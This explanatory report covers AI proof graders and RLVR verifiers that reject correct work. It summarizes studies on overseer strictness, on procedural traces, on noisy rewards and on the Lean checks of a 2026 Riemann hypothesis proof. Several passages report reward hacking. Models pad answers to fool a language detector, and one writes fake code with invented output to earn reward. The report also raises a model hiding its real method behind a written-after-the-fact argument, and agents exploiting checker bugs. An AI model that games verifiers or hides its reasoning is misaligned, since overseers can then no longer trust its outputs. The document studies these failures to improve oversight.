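GPT-5.5 rejected valid proofs much more often when the material was difficult. Kong and colleagues looked separately at 91 proofs, about half of them valid, of 31 qualifying-exam problems. GPT-5.5 accepted 53.3% of the valid proofs, down from 78.9% on the full set. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's acceptance rate fell by about ten percentage points. But Opus 4.8 accepted 96.5% of the same valid proofs and GLM-5.2 accepted 81.5%, both close to their rates on the full set. Although this subset is small, it shows that an average rate can hide how often a grader rejects the most advanced valid work.

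GPT-5.5 was also the best of the 11 entrants at proving these theorems. Entrants that were better at proving tended to score higher on invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean identical rankings). That score gives more credit for finding the right error, so it measures more than willingness to reject. Better provers also tended to accept fewer valid proofs, but this correlation was weaker (−0.49).

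Kong and colleagues suggest that detecting critical errors and constructing rigorous proofs are closely related abilities. This could make a grader too strict. Someone who writes rigorous proofs has to keep asking what supports each step, and a grader who asks the same of another author's proof will find many steps that the author saw no need to support. The provers' instructions encouraged this habit by telling the models to skip no computation and warning that the judge would penalize any unexplained step. But Kong and colleagues did not test whether such habits carry over into grading.

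The evidence that strong provers reject more valid proofs is also weak. With 11 entrants, a correlation as strong as −0.49 would arise by chance about one time in eight, and two of the entrants were the same model at different settings. Opus 4.8 was the third-best prover but accepted nearly every valid proof.

Nor does a grader have to reject so many valid proofs in order to catch errors. On the 94 proofs that Kong and colleagues held out from training, GPT-5.5 accepted 63.2% of the valid ones and rejected 80.0% of the invalid ones. In a single pass, the checker they trained from the much smaller Intern model accepted 18 percentage points more of the valid proofs and rejected only three points fewer of the invalid ones. (The comparison may flatter the trained checker, because their grading system supplies it with a reference solution.)

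### Requiring the checker to show a flaw

One way to restrain an over-strict grader is to require proof of each error. Sun's step-by-step checker, for example, can reject a step only after showing a definite error and confirming it.

The checker is just as strict before it verifies a step. It lists the other parts of the proof, the outside results, and the routine facts that the step relies on, and it has to explain why each outside result applies.

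Sun tested this on 21 AI-written proofs of research-level problems, 11 valid and 10 invalid, and compared it with simpler methods. The figures are averages over three runs. A rejection of an invalid proof counted as correct only if it identified a faulty step.

| Method | Valid proofs accepted (of 11) | Invalid proofs rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 8.3 | 7.7 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof at once | 7.3 | 8.0 |
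| Codex 5.4, sentence by sentence | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Step-by-step checker | 8.0 | 10.0 |

The step-by-step checker rejected all ten invalid proofs, but that is a very small sample. A checker that wrongly accepts 20% of invalid proofs would still reject all ten about 11% of the time. Compared with plain sentence-by-sentence reading, the step-by-step checker caught one more invalid proof but rejected one more valid proof, so it may only have been stricter rather than more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or significant gaps, although Sun suspects that its training data included online discussion of these proofs.

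Two of the proofs show why the checker would not supply missing assumptions. Both answered the question about semisimple Lie groups. It asks whether a certain kind of discrete group, if it contains an element of order two, can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has no rational homology above dimension zero. (The fundamental group records the loops in a space, and the universal cover is the space unrolled so that every loop can shrink to a point.)

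The valid proof shows that a certain whole number would have to be both even and equal to 1 or −1, which is impossible. The checker rejected this proof because the checker would not add the specialists' unstated assumption that the group is linear.

The invalid proof also relied on an unsupported claim, a general rule about how a quantity called the Euler characteristic behaves when one space covers another. The rule is false in the setting where the proof used it, but it looked plausible enough that all three simpler methods accepted the proof. A checker that readily grants missing premises would accept both proofs. To accept only the valid one, it has to distinguish a premise that is a convention of the field from one that is false.

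When Sun supplied the assumption and a sketch of the reference solution, the checker eventually verified the valid proof. It first marked one step as flawed because a web search had returned a different form of a series expansion. After investigating, it determined that the different form did not make the proof's version wrong, and reopened the step. The requirement to confirm a flaw therefore prevented at least one false rejection.

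Despite that requirement, the checker rejected two valid proofs of another problem, which divided by the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix. The definition allows those entries to be zero, as in the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), so the checker had found a real counterexample to the proofs as written. But experts in that area assume that their matrices have positive diagonals, so they accepted the proofs. The author could have answered the objection in one sentence. Sun therefore proposes that such a checker ask an expert when its verdict depends on an ambiguity like this.

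A checker can also reach a correct verdict for a bad reason. Sun shortened the invalid proof about Lie groups, added the linearity assumption, and ran the checker on it ten times. The checker withheld approval in nine runs. But when it called the step flawed, it objected that the step contradicted earlier statements. The step was part of a proof by contradiction, which is supposed to reach a contradiction, so the same objection would lead the checker to reject many valid proofs.

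### Marking down a correct refutation

Graders can also reject correct reasoning because it does not do what the question asked. One exercise in the benchmark of Gonzalez and colleagues asked for a proof that a network has only one minimum spanning tree (a set of links that connects every point with the least total weight) exactly when two properties hold. Part of this statement is false, and some solvers noticed and gave a counterexample.

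DeepSeek-V3 accepted the counterexample as "mathematically accurate" but gave the answer a failing 0.75 because the answer refuted the statement instead of proving it. Gemini 3.0 Pro made a similar deduction but gave a passing 0.9. The judges had instructions to grade only by the rubric, which may have made them less likely to credit an answer that departed from the task.

This is not a clear example of false rejection, because the answer probably deserved to fail for a reason that DeepSeek-V3 missed. The answer claimed that one of the two properties is equivalent to having a single minimum spanning tree, and DeepSeek-V3 praised it for showing this. A human expert called the same claim wrong when grading GPT-5 Pro's answer, and gave that answer 0.25.

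The judges' tendency to defer to the question caused clearer errors when it led them to accept incorrect reasoning. When an algebra exercise asked for a proof of a false statement, nearly all of the leading judges gave 0.9 to answers that "proved" it with invented facts. The human experts gave those answers little or no credit. An overseer that rewards the conclusion a task expects will be unreliable when the correct answer is that the task contains a mistake.

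### How an account of the reasoning changes the verdict

AI agents often submit their work with an account of how they did it, which researchers call a procedural trace. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such traces affect an AI overseer when the work and the evidence stay the same.

The study used 19 tasks about choosing a restaurant. In one, a user wanted the best French restaurant in Nashville that met requirements for budget, food and service. The overseer saw four candidates, seven excerpts from reviews and an assistant's recommendation, and had to accept or reject the recommendation. The recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one. If it broke one, at least one of the excerpts revealed the problem.

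The researchers gave the overseer either no trace, a four-step summary, a seven-step walkthrough in which the assistant claimed to have checked each requirement, or that walkthrough with an added claim to have re-examined one particular requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement that the recommendation violated. The traces came from a template and did not record any model's actual reasoning. Five overseers made 4,551 usable judgments.

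Overseers caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations whichever trace they saw, but they rejected more of the correct ones when the trace was confident. The table shows the combined results for all five overseers when the excerpts did not identify the restaurant.

| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% |
| Summary | 99% | 50% |
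| Detailed walkthrough | 100% | 60% |
| Walkthrough with the extra claim | 100% | 60% |

Across all the conditions, the detailed walkthrough made the odds of a false rejection 2.82 times as high as with no trace (95% confidence interval 1.95 to 4.08). False rejections became less than 2.82 times as common, because odds compare rejections with acceptances and so grow faster than the percentage of rejections.

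Chen and colleagues conclude that traces made the overseers stricter without making them less sensitive. The overseers certainly became readier to reject, but it is less certain that their sensitivity stayed the same. They were already catching nearly every error, and estimates of sensitivity are unstable when a rate is so close to 100%.

The researchers also argue that the overseers reacted to the claims of checking, not the length of the trace, because the longest trace did no more harm than the second longest. But the longest trace was only one step longer. The walkthrough was also longer than the summary and contained more such claims, so the experiment cannot clearly separate the two explanations.

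In half of the judgments, each excerpt had a label with the name of the restaurant it described. These labels cut the odds of a false rejection to 0.34 times the odds without them. The next table shows how often each overseer rejected correct recommendations with no trace and with the longest trace.

| Overseer | Without labels | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% → 96% | 25% → 65% |
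| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% → 75% | 26% → 54% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 37% → 58% | 5% → 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% → 37% | little change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22% → 30% | little change |

The overseers had to explain each decision, and the researchers classified the reasons for all 934 false rejections. Without labels, about 60% of the reasons were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review was about, a reason that disappeared when labels were included. This complaint was fair. An overseer that cannot connect the evidence to the recommendation might reasonably answer "this is not yet shown", but the test only let it accept or reject.

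Labels solved only part of the problem, since longer traces still increased false rejections by three of the overseers. In about half of the remaining reasons, the overseer treated a requirement as failed because no review positively confirmed it. Most of the others cited unfavorable evidence about the restaurant. Some of those objections may have been arguable, because whether a restaurant has good food is less clear-cut than whether a proof is valid.

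An overseer's confidence could in principle show which rejections need a second look. Gemma's confidence averaged 75.6 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91.3 when it rightly accepted one. But for Qwen, which made the most false rejections, the averages were 94.4 and 94.9, so no confidence cutoff would have separated its mistakes from its correct decisions. Qwen was probably confident that the evidence did not meet its standard, and it was often right about that, but its confidence did not measure whether the standard itself was right, which was the problem.

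Chen and colleagues calculate that, given these extra rejections, a detailed trace is worth showing only when a missed error does at least about 15 times as much harm as a false rejection. This assumes that half of the recommendations are correct. If 90% are correct, the same error rates raise the threshold to about 135 times.

They suggest that people who use a susceptible overseer shorten or remove the trace. This makes sense when the trace is only evidence for work that the overseer can check in other ways. It would not help with a mathematical proof, where the overseer has to judge the reasoning itself.

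### Pedantry and unfamiliarity

A pedantic grader rejects an argument for lacking detail it doesn't need, even when the argument is ordinary. A grader may also reject an unfamiliar argument because it hasn't learned what makes that type of argument correct. The false rejections in these tests mostly look like pedantry, including nearly all of GPT-5.5's. The three that Sun found came from unstated conventions, which is closer to unfamiliarity, but they involved missing background knowledge rather than a new type of inference.

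None of the five studies compared familiar and unfamiliar arguments that were equally correct, so their error rates don't show how often an AI grader would reject a paper like Heegner's. Most of the mathematical problems came from exams, textbooks and competitions, and such problems usually have solutions by known methods. The restaurant task required no unusual reasoning. The rate for a paper like Heegner's could be higher than on exam problems, but it could also be lower than for human referees, since a language model may have been trained on a forgotten book that no living specialist knows well.

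Ma and colleagues provide indirect evidence by comparing o3's grades with and without the reference solution and marking scheme. Without them, o3 gave proofs that experts scored from 0 to 2 an average of 1.7 points too many. It gave proofs that experts scored from 5 to 7 about 0.8 points fewer than it did with the extra material. Lacking this material therefore made o3's grades separate good proofs from bad ones less well, rather than making o3 stricter on all proofs.

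In the same study, ProofGrader sometimes gave too much credit to solutions that mirrored the structure of the marking scheme, even when their central claims were false. When Ma and colleagues told o3 to penalize any departure from the marking scheme, the average score it gave fell from almost exactly the experts' level to 0.3 points below it, and it ranked the proofs less accurately. The same instruction helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been too generous. Ma and colleagues did not report separately how the instruction affected valid proofs that took an unexpected route.

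Gonzalez and colleagues also had their judges grade the proofs with a rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them. DeepSeek-V3 then failed 16.1% of the proofs that the experts had passed, up from 12.3%. This shows that a rule about acceptable methods can lead a judge to reject correct work by following its instructions.

Models that the researchers didn't test may also have different error rates. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, for example, have similar sensitivity but differ widely in strictness.

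A direct test would need four versions of each proof. Researchers could write a valid proof in familiar terms, rewrite it in equal detail using terms that few graders know, and then plant the same error in a copy of each. The rates at which a grader rejected valid proofs and accepted flawed ones would together show whether unfamiliar terms had made it stricter or less able to tell the two apart. A more lenient cutoff might correct the added strictness, but no change of cutoff could correct the reduced ability to detect errors.

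## What wrongly rejected answers do to a model in training

When a verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer in training, the model becomes less likely to give that answer again, because developers use the verifier's verdicts as rewards. A false rejection on a benchmark lowers the model's score but doesn't change the model.

The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier scores each answer 0 or 1. In mathematics the verifier usually ignores the reasoning and compares the final answer with a reference answer. In programming it runs tests. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe each round of training in four steps:

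1. The model writes a group of answers to one problem.
2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's "advantage".
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative ones become less likely.

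Suppose the model writes eight answers and four are correct. With an accurate verifier, each correct answer gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer gets −1. If the verifier wrongly rejects one correct answer, the three accepted answers each get +1.29 and the other five each get −0.77. Training then discourages the rejected correct answer as strongly as the wrong ones.

On a hard problem, perhaps only one of the eight answers is correct. If the verifier rejects it, all eight rewards are 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from a problem it has solved.

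### How often verifiers reject correct answers

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model answer each of over 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected about 226,000 answers that were in the required format. Two other language models both classified 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, as correct. The researchers checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found only one misclassified.

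This figure, over 38%, is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract describes it as a share of the model's responses. The model wrote about a million answers, so the checker probably rejected about one correct answer in ten. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report similar rates for other rule-based checkers in mathematics, but rates of 42% to 65% on general-science questions.

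The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the model's answer or the reference answer. The next was differences in formatting and notation, such as writing an interval where the reference had an inequality. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks 12/36 wrong because the reference answer is 1/3.

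When Xu and colleagues trained models on difficult problems, Prime Verifier wrongly rejected about 20% of answers. Early in training, it rejected every answer to half of the problems, while the language models that also checked the answers did so for only 35%. The models being trained learned nothing from the 15% of problems that made up the difference, although they had solved each of them at least once.

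To fix this, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a small language model that rechecks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects. It added about 6% overhead to training. The table shows the accuracy of two models after training with and without TinyV.

| Model and verifier | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
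| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

The largest gains were on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. The other differences are mostly small, and the drop on AMC amounts to one question. The training set also consisted of problems on which Prime Verifier had wrongly rejected answers, so TinyV would probably help less with an ordinary set of problems. But the researchers also used Prime Verifier to grade the other three benchmarks, and it may have wrongly rejected some of the trained models' answers there.

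Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, identified false rejections without relying on another model's judgment. Xin rewrote reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as by adding a period, so any rejection was provably wrong. The audit collected 307,420 verdicts from four checkers, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent answers. Two of the checkers were different settings of the same software library, and they disagreed about half the time.

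With the library's default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. These would be easy to fix, but a more tolerant checker can accept wrong answers. One of the four checkers allowed a small relative difference between numbers and accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

Xin's rates don't show how often false rejections occur in training, because models don't write all of these variants equally often. The rates also have little to do with unfamiliar reasoning. A checker that checks only the final answer will accept even a very strange method if its answer is in the expected form, whereas a verifier that reads the whole argument, like the AI graders of proofs, can reject the method itself.

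### Correcting for a known error rate

Cai and colleagues treat the verifier's errors as random. The verifier accepts an incorrect answer with probability ρ0 and rejects a correct one with probability ρ1, so the average reward r is 1 − ρ1 for correct answers and ρ0 for incorrect ones.

If we know both rates, we can look for a corrected reward, ar + b, that averages 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones:

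a(1 − ρ1) + b = 1

aρ0 + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives a = 1/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1). The second equation then gives b = −aρ0, so

corrected reward = (r − ρ0) / (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)

For example, if ρ0 is 5% and ρ1 is 20%, an accepted answer gets a reward of 0.95/0.75 ≈ 1.27 and a rejected one gets −0.05/0.75 ≈ −0.07. Correct answers then average 0.8 × 1.27 − 0.2 × 0.07 = 1, as they should.

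This corrects the average without identifying which rejected answers were right. It also becomes erratic when the verifier is poor. If ρ0 and ρ1 add up to 0.9, the formula multiplies every difference in reward by ten, including differences due to chance.

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the usual training procedure cancels the correction. Step 3 subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the effect of adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive number. They therefore either leave out the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that accurate rewards would have.

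The version of the correction without the division raised accuracy on grade-school word problems from 52.5% to 59.2% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 70.9% to 73.2% for Qwen3-0.6B. The verifier used in these tests rejected about 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of incorrect ones.

Cai and colleagues also have a correction that needs only ρ1, the share of correct answers that the verifier rejects. Developers can estimate this rate during training by sending about a tenth of the rejected answers to a small language model. According to Gupta and Joshi, this correction raised a model's score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the researchers made the verifier's false rejections depend on format. With real verifiers, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

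### Slower learning or a worse result

Rad and colleagues use the same two error rates to predict whether training will succeed. They define

J = 1 − ρ0 − ρ1

which is the share of correct answers accepted minus the share of incorrect answers accepted. The average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, training makes correct answers more common. If J is zero, it has no consistent direction, and if J is negative, it makes the model worse.

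The theory predicts that errors affect the speed of training but not its final result, as long as J stays positive. With J at 0.5, training would need roughly twice as many steps to make the same progress. The researchers tested this by training a model to write Python programs while flipping some of its rewards at random, and learning did turn into unlearning as J fell below zero.

Other experiments suggest that final accuracy can suffer too. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small models trained with random errors stayed less accurate even when the researchers greatly increased the number of answers per problem. This does not quite test the theory, which predicts that more training steps would close the gap.

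El Mansouri and colleagues give a clearer reason for a lasting loss of accuracy. Many training runs include a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Verifier errors weaken the reward but leave the penalty unchanged, so training settles at a lower accuracy however long it continues. Rad and colleagues predict that training will reach the same result despite errors, but this therefore holds only without such a penalty.

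These studies also differ on which error does more harm. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that accuracy fell faster with false rejections than with false acceptances. Gupta and Joshi report that in programming experiments by Rad and colleagues, the model scored 20.8 without errors, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections, and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, with J at 0.3 in both cases with errors. The tasks and models were different, so experiments with random errors alone don't seem to settle which error is worse.

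### A method the verifier seldom recognizes

All of this assumes that the verifier is equally likely to reject any correct answer. A verifier that has trouble with unfamiliar arguments breaks this assumption. Suppose that a model can use either of two methods, and that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer. (The figures are invented.)

| | Familiar method | Unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 50% | 80% |
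| Correct answers that the verifier accepts | 100% | 30% |
| Average reward | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The unfamiliar method is right 80% of the time, compared with 50% for the familiar method. But the verifier accepts only 30% of the unfamiliar method's correct answers, so that method earns an average reward of 0.24 (0.8 × 0.3), while the familiar method earns 0.50. If the model starts by using each method half of the time, it is right 65% of the time and its average reward is 0.37. Training moves it toward the familiar method until its average reward has risen to 0.50 and its accuracy has fallen to 50%. With an accurate verifier, training would have raised its accuracy to 80%.

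At the start of training, the verifier accepts 57% of correct answers (0.37/0.65) and no incorrect ones, so J is 0.57. Rad and colleagues' theory would predict steady improvement at that value, but it assumes that every type of correct answer is equally likely to be accepted, which is not true here.

Cai and colleagues' correction does not help either. With ρ0 at 0 and ρ1 at 43%, it divides every reward by 0.57, so the average reward becomes 0.88 for the familiar method and only 0.42 for the unfamiliar one. Dividing the unfamiliar method's rewards by its own acceptance rate of 0.3 would give the correct average of 0.80, but the developers would have to know which method produced each answer and how often the verifier accepts correct answers that use that method.

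If the familiar method succeeds 50% of the time and the unfamiliar one 80%, training favors the unfamiliar method only if the verifier accepts more than 62.5% of its correct answers. In general, the acceptance rate has to exceed the familiar method's success rate divided by the unfamiliar method's. If the verifier also accepts 5% of wrong answers, the threshold rises to about 64%, because the familiar method produces more wrong answers.

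The same rule shows that an unfamiliar method is most at risk where a familiar one works fairly well. On harder problems, the familiar method might succeed only 10% of the time. If the unfamiliar one still succeeds 80% of the time, it needs an acceptance rate of only 12.5% to earn as much reward, so even the verifier in the table would reward it more.

Real verifiers reject some kinds of correct answers much more often than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier, working without reference answers, that rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. However, these figures compare problems of different difficulty, not different methods of solving them.

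*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies how false acceptances can make reward rise while correctness falls. The same thing happens in the two-method example, where there are no false acceptances. A rising reward is therefore poor evidence that a model is improving, whether the verifier accepts wrong answers or rejects correct ones.

### False rejections that only caused a delay

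In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers that made errors in particular cases, following a fixed pattern. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. Both models started at about 20% accuracy and reached about 90% with an accurate verifier.

In one experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer that contained a common formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and ended up about as accurate as they would have been with correct rewards.

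In a more extreme experiment, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. Nearly all correct answers failed at first, and learning took longer to start, but both models recovered. Qwen switched to Chinese. OLMo added repetitive English words to its answers, which kept the language-detection program from classifying them as English.

False acceptances did more lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every answer earned a reward by about step 50. The rewards then did little to make the models more precise, and their accuracy stopped rising.

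When the verifier accepted any answer containing a certain word, the effect on the model depended on the word. With "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word and mostly reasoned correctly, but its accuracy leveled off too early. With "python", the model wrote imitation computer code with an invented output. Gupta and Joshi give this model's final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for training without errors.

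The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these results. The researchers halved the range of wrong answers that the verifier accepted, leaving only those on one side of the correct value. This lowered the initial false acceptance rate but made final accuracy worse, probably because it taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

The two errors had different effects because only the false acceptances let the models earn rewards for wrong answers. Under the false rejections, the models still had to be right to earn a reward, so they kept learning arithmetic once they had found a form that the verifier accepted.

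### What decides between delay and loss

Egashira and colleagues found that false rejections mostly cause delay, but in the two-method example a better method disappears. The outcomes differ because the model has to give up different things to avoid rejection.

| What the verifier rejects | How the model can avoid rejection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with a formatting mark | Leave out the mark | Delay |
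| Correct answers in English | Change language or trick the detector | Longer delay |
| Every answer in a whole subject | No way | No learning in that subject |
| 70% of correct answers by one method | Use another method | Loss of the method (calculated, not tested) |

The models in the arithmetic experiments could change how they wrote an answer without changing how they added the numbers. There was also no worse method that the verifier accepted more often. In the two-method example, the model can avoid rejection only by using a method that is right less often.

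The model also has to produce an acceptable answer by chance before training can reinforce it. Suppose that a fifth of its answers are correct and one in a hundred of those is in a form the verifier accepts. With four answers per problem, as in the arithmetic experiments, only about 0.8% of problems would yield any reward. If the model never wrote an acceptable answer, training could not begin, because RLVR only changes how often the model gives answers it can already give.

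A model might also keep using the unfamiliar method but hide it, by writing out a familiar argument for the answer afterward, much as Archimedes did with his balancing method. The verifier would accept the answer, and the false rejections would only have caused a delay. But readers would no longer see how the model had found the answer. None of these experiments tested this, although the tricks that Qwen and OLMo learned show that models can change their presentation to suit a verifier.

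The mathematical results apply most directly to verifiers that check only a final answer. When developers reward whole proofs or research plans, the model may have to change its method to satisfy the verifier. Gupta and Joshi note that most of the training studies they reviewed used mathematical tasks, and nearly all trained a Qwen model. The evidence that false rejections are fairly harmless therefore comes mostly from conditions that favor that result.

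Training can drive out unfamiliar methods even when the verifier makes no mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) points out that a reward of 0 or 1 is the same for all correct solutions, so greater accuracy does not determine which of them the model will use. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the correct type of answer that is most common at the start of training eventually displaces the others. An experiment on false rejection would therefore need to include an accurate verifier for comparison, to show how much of the loss of unfamiliar methods was due to the rejections.

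Repairing the verifier may not bring back a method that has already become rare. If the model uses the method in one answer out of a thousand, the method appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers, so the repaired verifier can rarely reward it. Developers could return to an earlier version of the model, but only if they know that the model has lost something.

Developers cannot identify wrongly rejected answers from the rewards alone, because these answers score 0, just as wrong answers do. Similarly, Moya and colleagues prove that the information available during training is generally not enough to detect false acceptances without separate audits. To find false rejections, developers could sample rejected answers, group them by method and have someone recheck them. This is fairly easy when an answer was rejected for its notation, since another language model can recognize that 12/36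 equals 1/3. When it was rejected for an unfamiliar method, the second checker has to understand that method.

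## How mathematicians received AI proofs they could not read

Lean's kernel can accept a proof whose method no person understands. In November 2026 it accepted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that nobody had read, and mathematicians had to decide whether to believe the theorem on that basis. Many did, though some still refused to call the argument a proof.

### Two announcements on one day

Alpöge released his proof on Friday, 20 November. IANS (2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of nearly 17.4 million lines of Lean. The archive proves five theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis and its extension to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe how primes are spread among sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, ….

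No readable paper came with the code. Alpöge wrote in his note that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, but the following Monday he admitted he was joking. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. Alpöge said the argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's method for a similar problem, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. He expected others to simplify the argument greatly.

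The mathematician Terence Tao announced three new results that day in decreasing order of how "digested" they were. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) puts a human-readable proof about the flow of fluids first and the Riemann proof last.

A few hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo with a proposed proof of the generalized hypothesis. In *Hurried Announcement*, Vakil (2026) wrote that the work was "all human, with no AI". Brian Conrad, also at Stanford, had studied it for months, and Vakil had great faith in his judgment. The plan had been to give Masullo a year to polish the text, but Vakil now thought others should be able to check it at once.

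Masullo's approach builds on a formula that relates primes to the zeros of Riemann's function. Alain Connes had proved a version for finitely many primes in 1998, and Masullo wanted to extend it to all of them. 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), a Chinese news report from the next day, found more than 300 pages of the early chapters largely complete. But the section that should put the pieces together contains only a heading and a footnote reading "Include section." The chapter that should derive the hypothesis is two pages long, and the theorems it needs are not fully stated. According to IANS, Vakil said that Masullo's proof could not be accepted until these problems were fixed.

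Masullo's draft had most of the features that make mathematicians comfortable with an argument: a human author, ordinary prose, a well-known approach and the support of a respected expert. These were good reasons to read it, but the argument was still missing a section. The draft's readability helped readers find the gaps within a day. "Not yet shown" was the right verdict, and Masullo can still try to complete the argument.

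### The four checks

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, began testing Alpöge's code as soon as it came out. He reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that every file had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. By that evening two independently written checkers had accepted the whole proof.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct. They based this on four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, had published on the Xena blog on 12 November. That was eight days before the proof appeared, so nobody could accuse the communities of choosing a standard to suit the result.

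| Check | Failure it rules out | How the Riemann proof passed |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement matches the mathematical claim | A valid proof of the wrong statement | It used Mathlib's own statement, which experts had vetted |
| The code compiles | Missing files, or code that Lean cannot process | Dozens of people compiled it |
| The code proves that exact statement | A different statement under the same name, or a hidden assumption | Two programs compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
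| The proof is valid | A bug in the kernel, or code that interferes with the checking | Several independent checkers accepted an exported copy |

The first check is the only one that needs a person with mathematical judgment, and for the Riemann hypothesis it is easy. The hypothesis is about the Riemann zeta function, ζ, which has no finite value at 1. Mathlib's statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist who reads Lean can compare this statement with a textbook in minutes, without looking at the proof.

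The second check can take a lot of computing power when the proof is large. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. He did not suggest that the proof was wrong, but he told the company that he could make no claim about it until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

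A Lean file can compile without proving its theorem, because Lean allows a placeholder where the proof should be. An author could also redefine a term so that a theorem with the right name had a different meaning. To rule this out, the community wrote a file containing only the official statement and the Mathlib definitions behind it, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched the official statement. Sutherland also found that the theorem depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the archive's copy of Mathlib was identical to the official one.

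The fourth check deals with faults in the kernel. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026 and found several in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of writing the required proof. Breitner had never seen an agent try this unless asked, but he still built a checker called con-leche, which has a formal proof that it cannot accept a false statement, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

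Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof in just over three minutes. It and the other checkers worked on a copy of the proof exported as plain data, so hidden code in the source files could not affect them.

Agreement among these checkers is much stronger evidence than agreement among repeated passes by one language model. Different people wrote them in different programming languages, so a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. The checkers could all share a flaw in Lean's logic, but the proof behind con-leche addresses this.

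The versions of con-leche and a similar checker that came with Lean could not process one type of definition in Alpöge's code, so they stopped and returned a code meaning "declined", which Sutherland lists as "not a rejection". The newest version of con-leche supported the definition and accepted the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its default step limit on five files and passed them when Sutherland raised the limit. These programs distinguished between being unable to check a proof and finding it wrong, which Heegner's readers had failed to do.

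### Why the checks could outweigh the odds

Before the checks, mathematicians had good reason to doubt an unreadable proof of the most famous problem in their subject. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 10,000 claimed proofs of such a problem is correct, and that a referee accepts 80% of correct proofs and 5% of incorrect ones. The odds that a proof is correct start at 1 to 9,999. The referee's acceptance would multiply them by 16, which still leaves the proof with less than a 0.2% chance of being correct.

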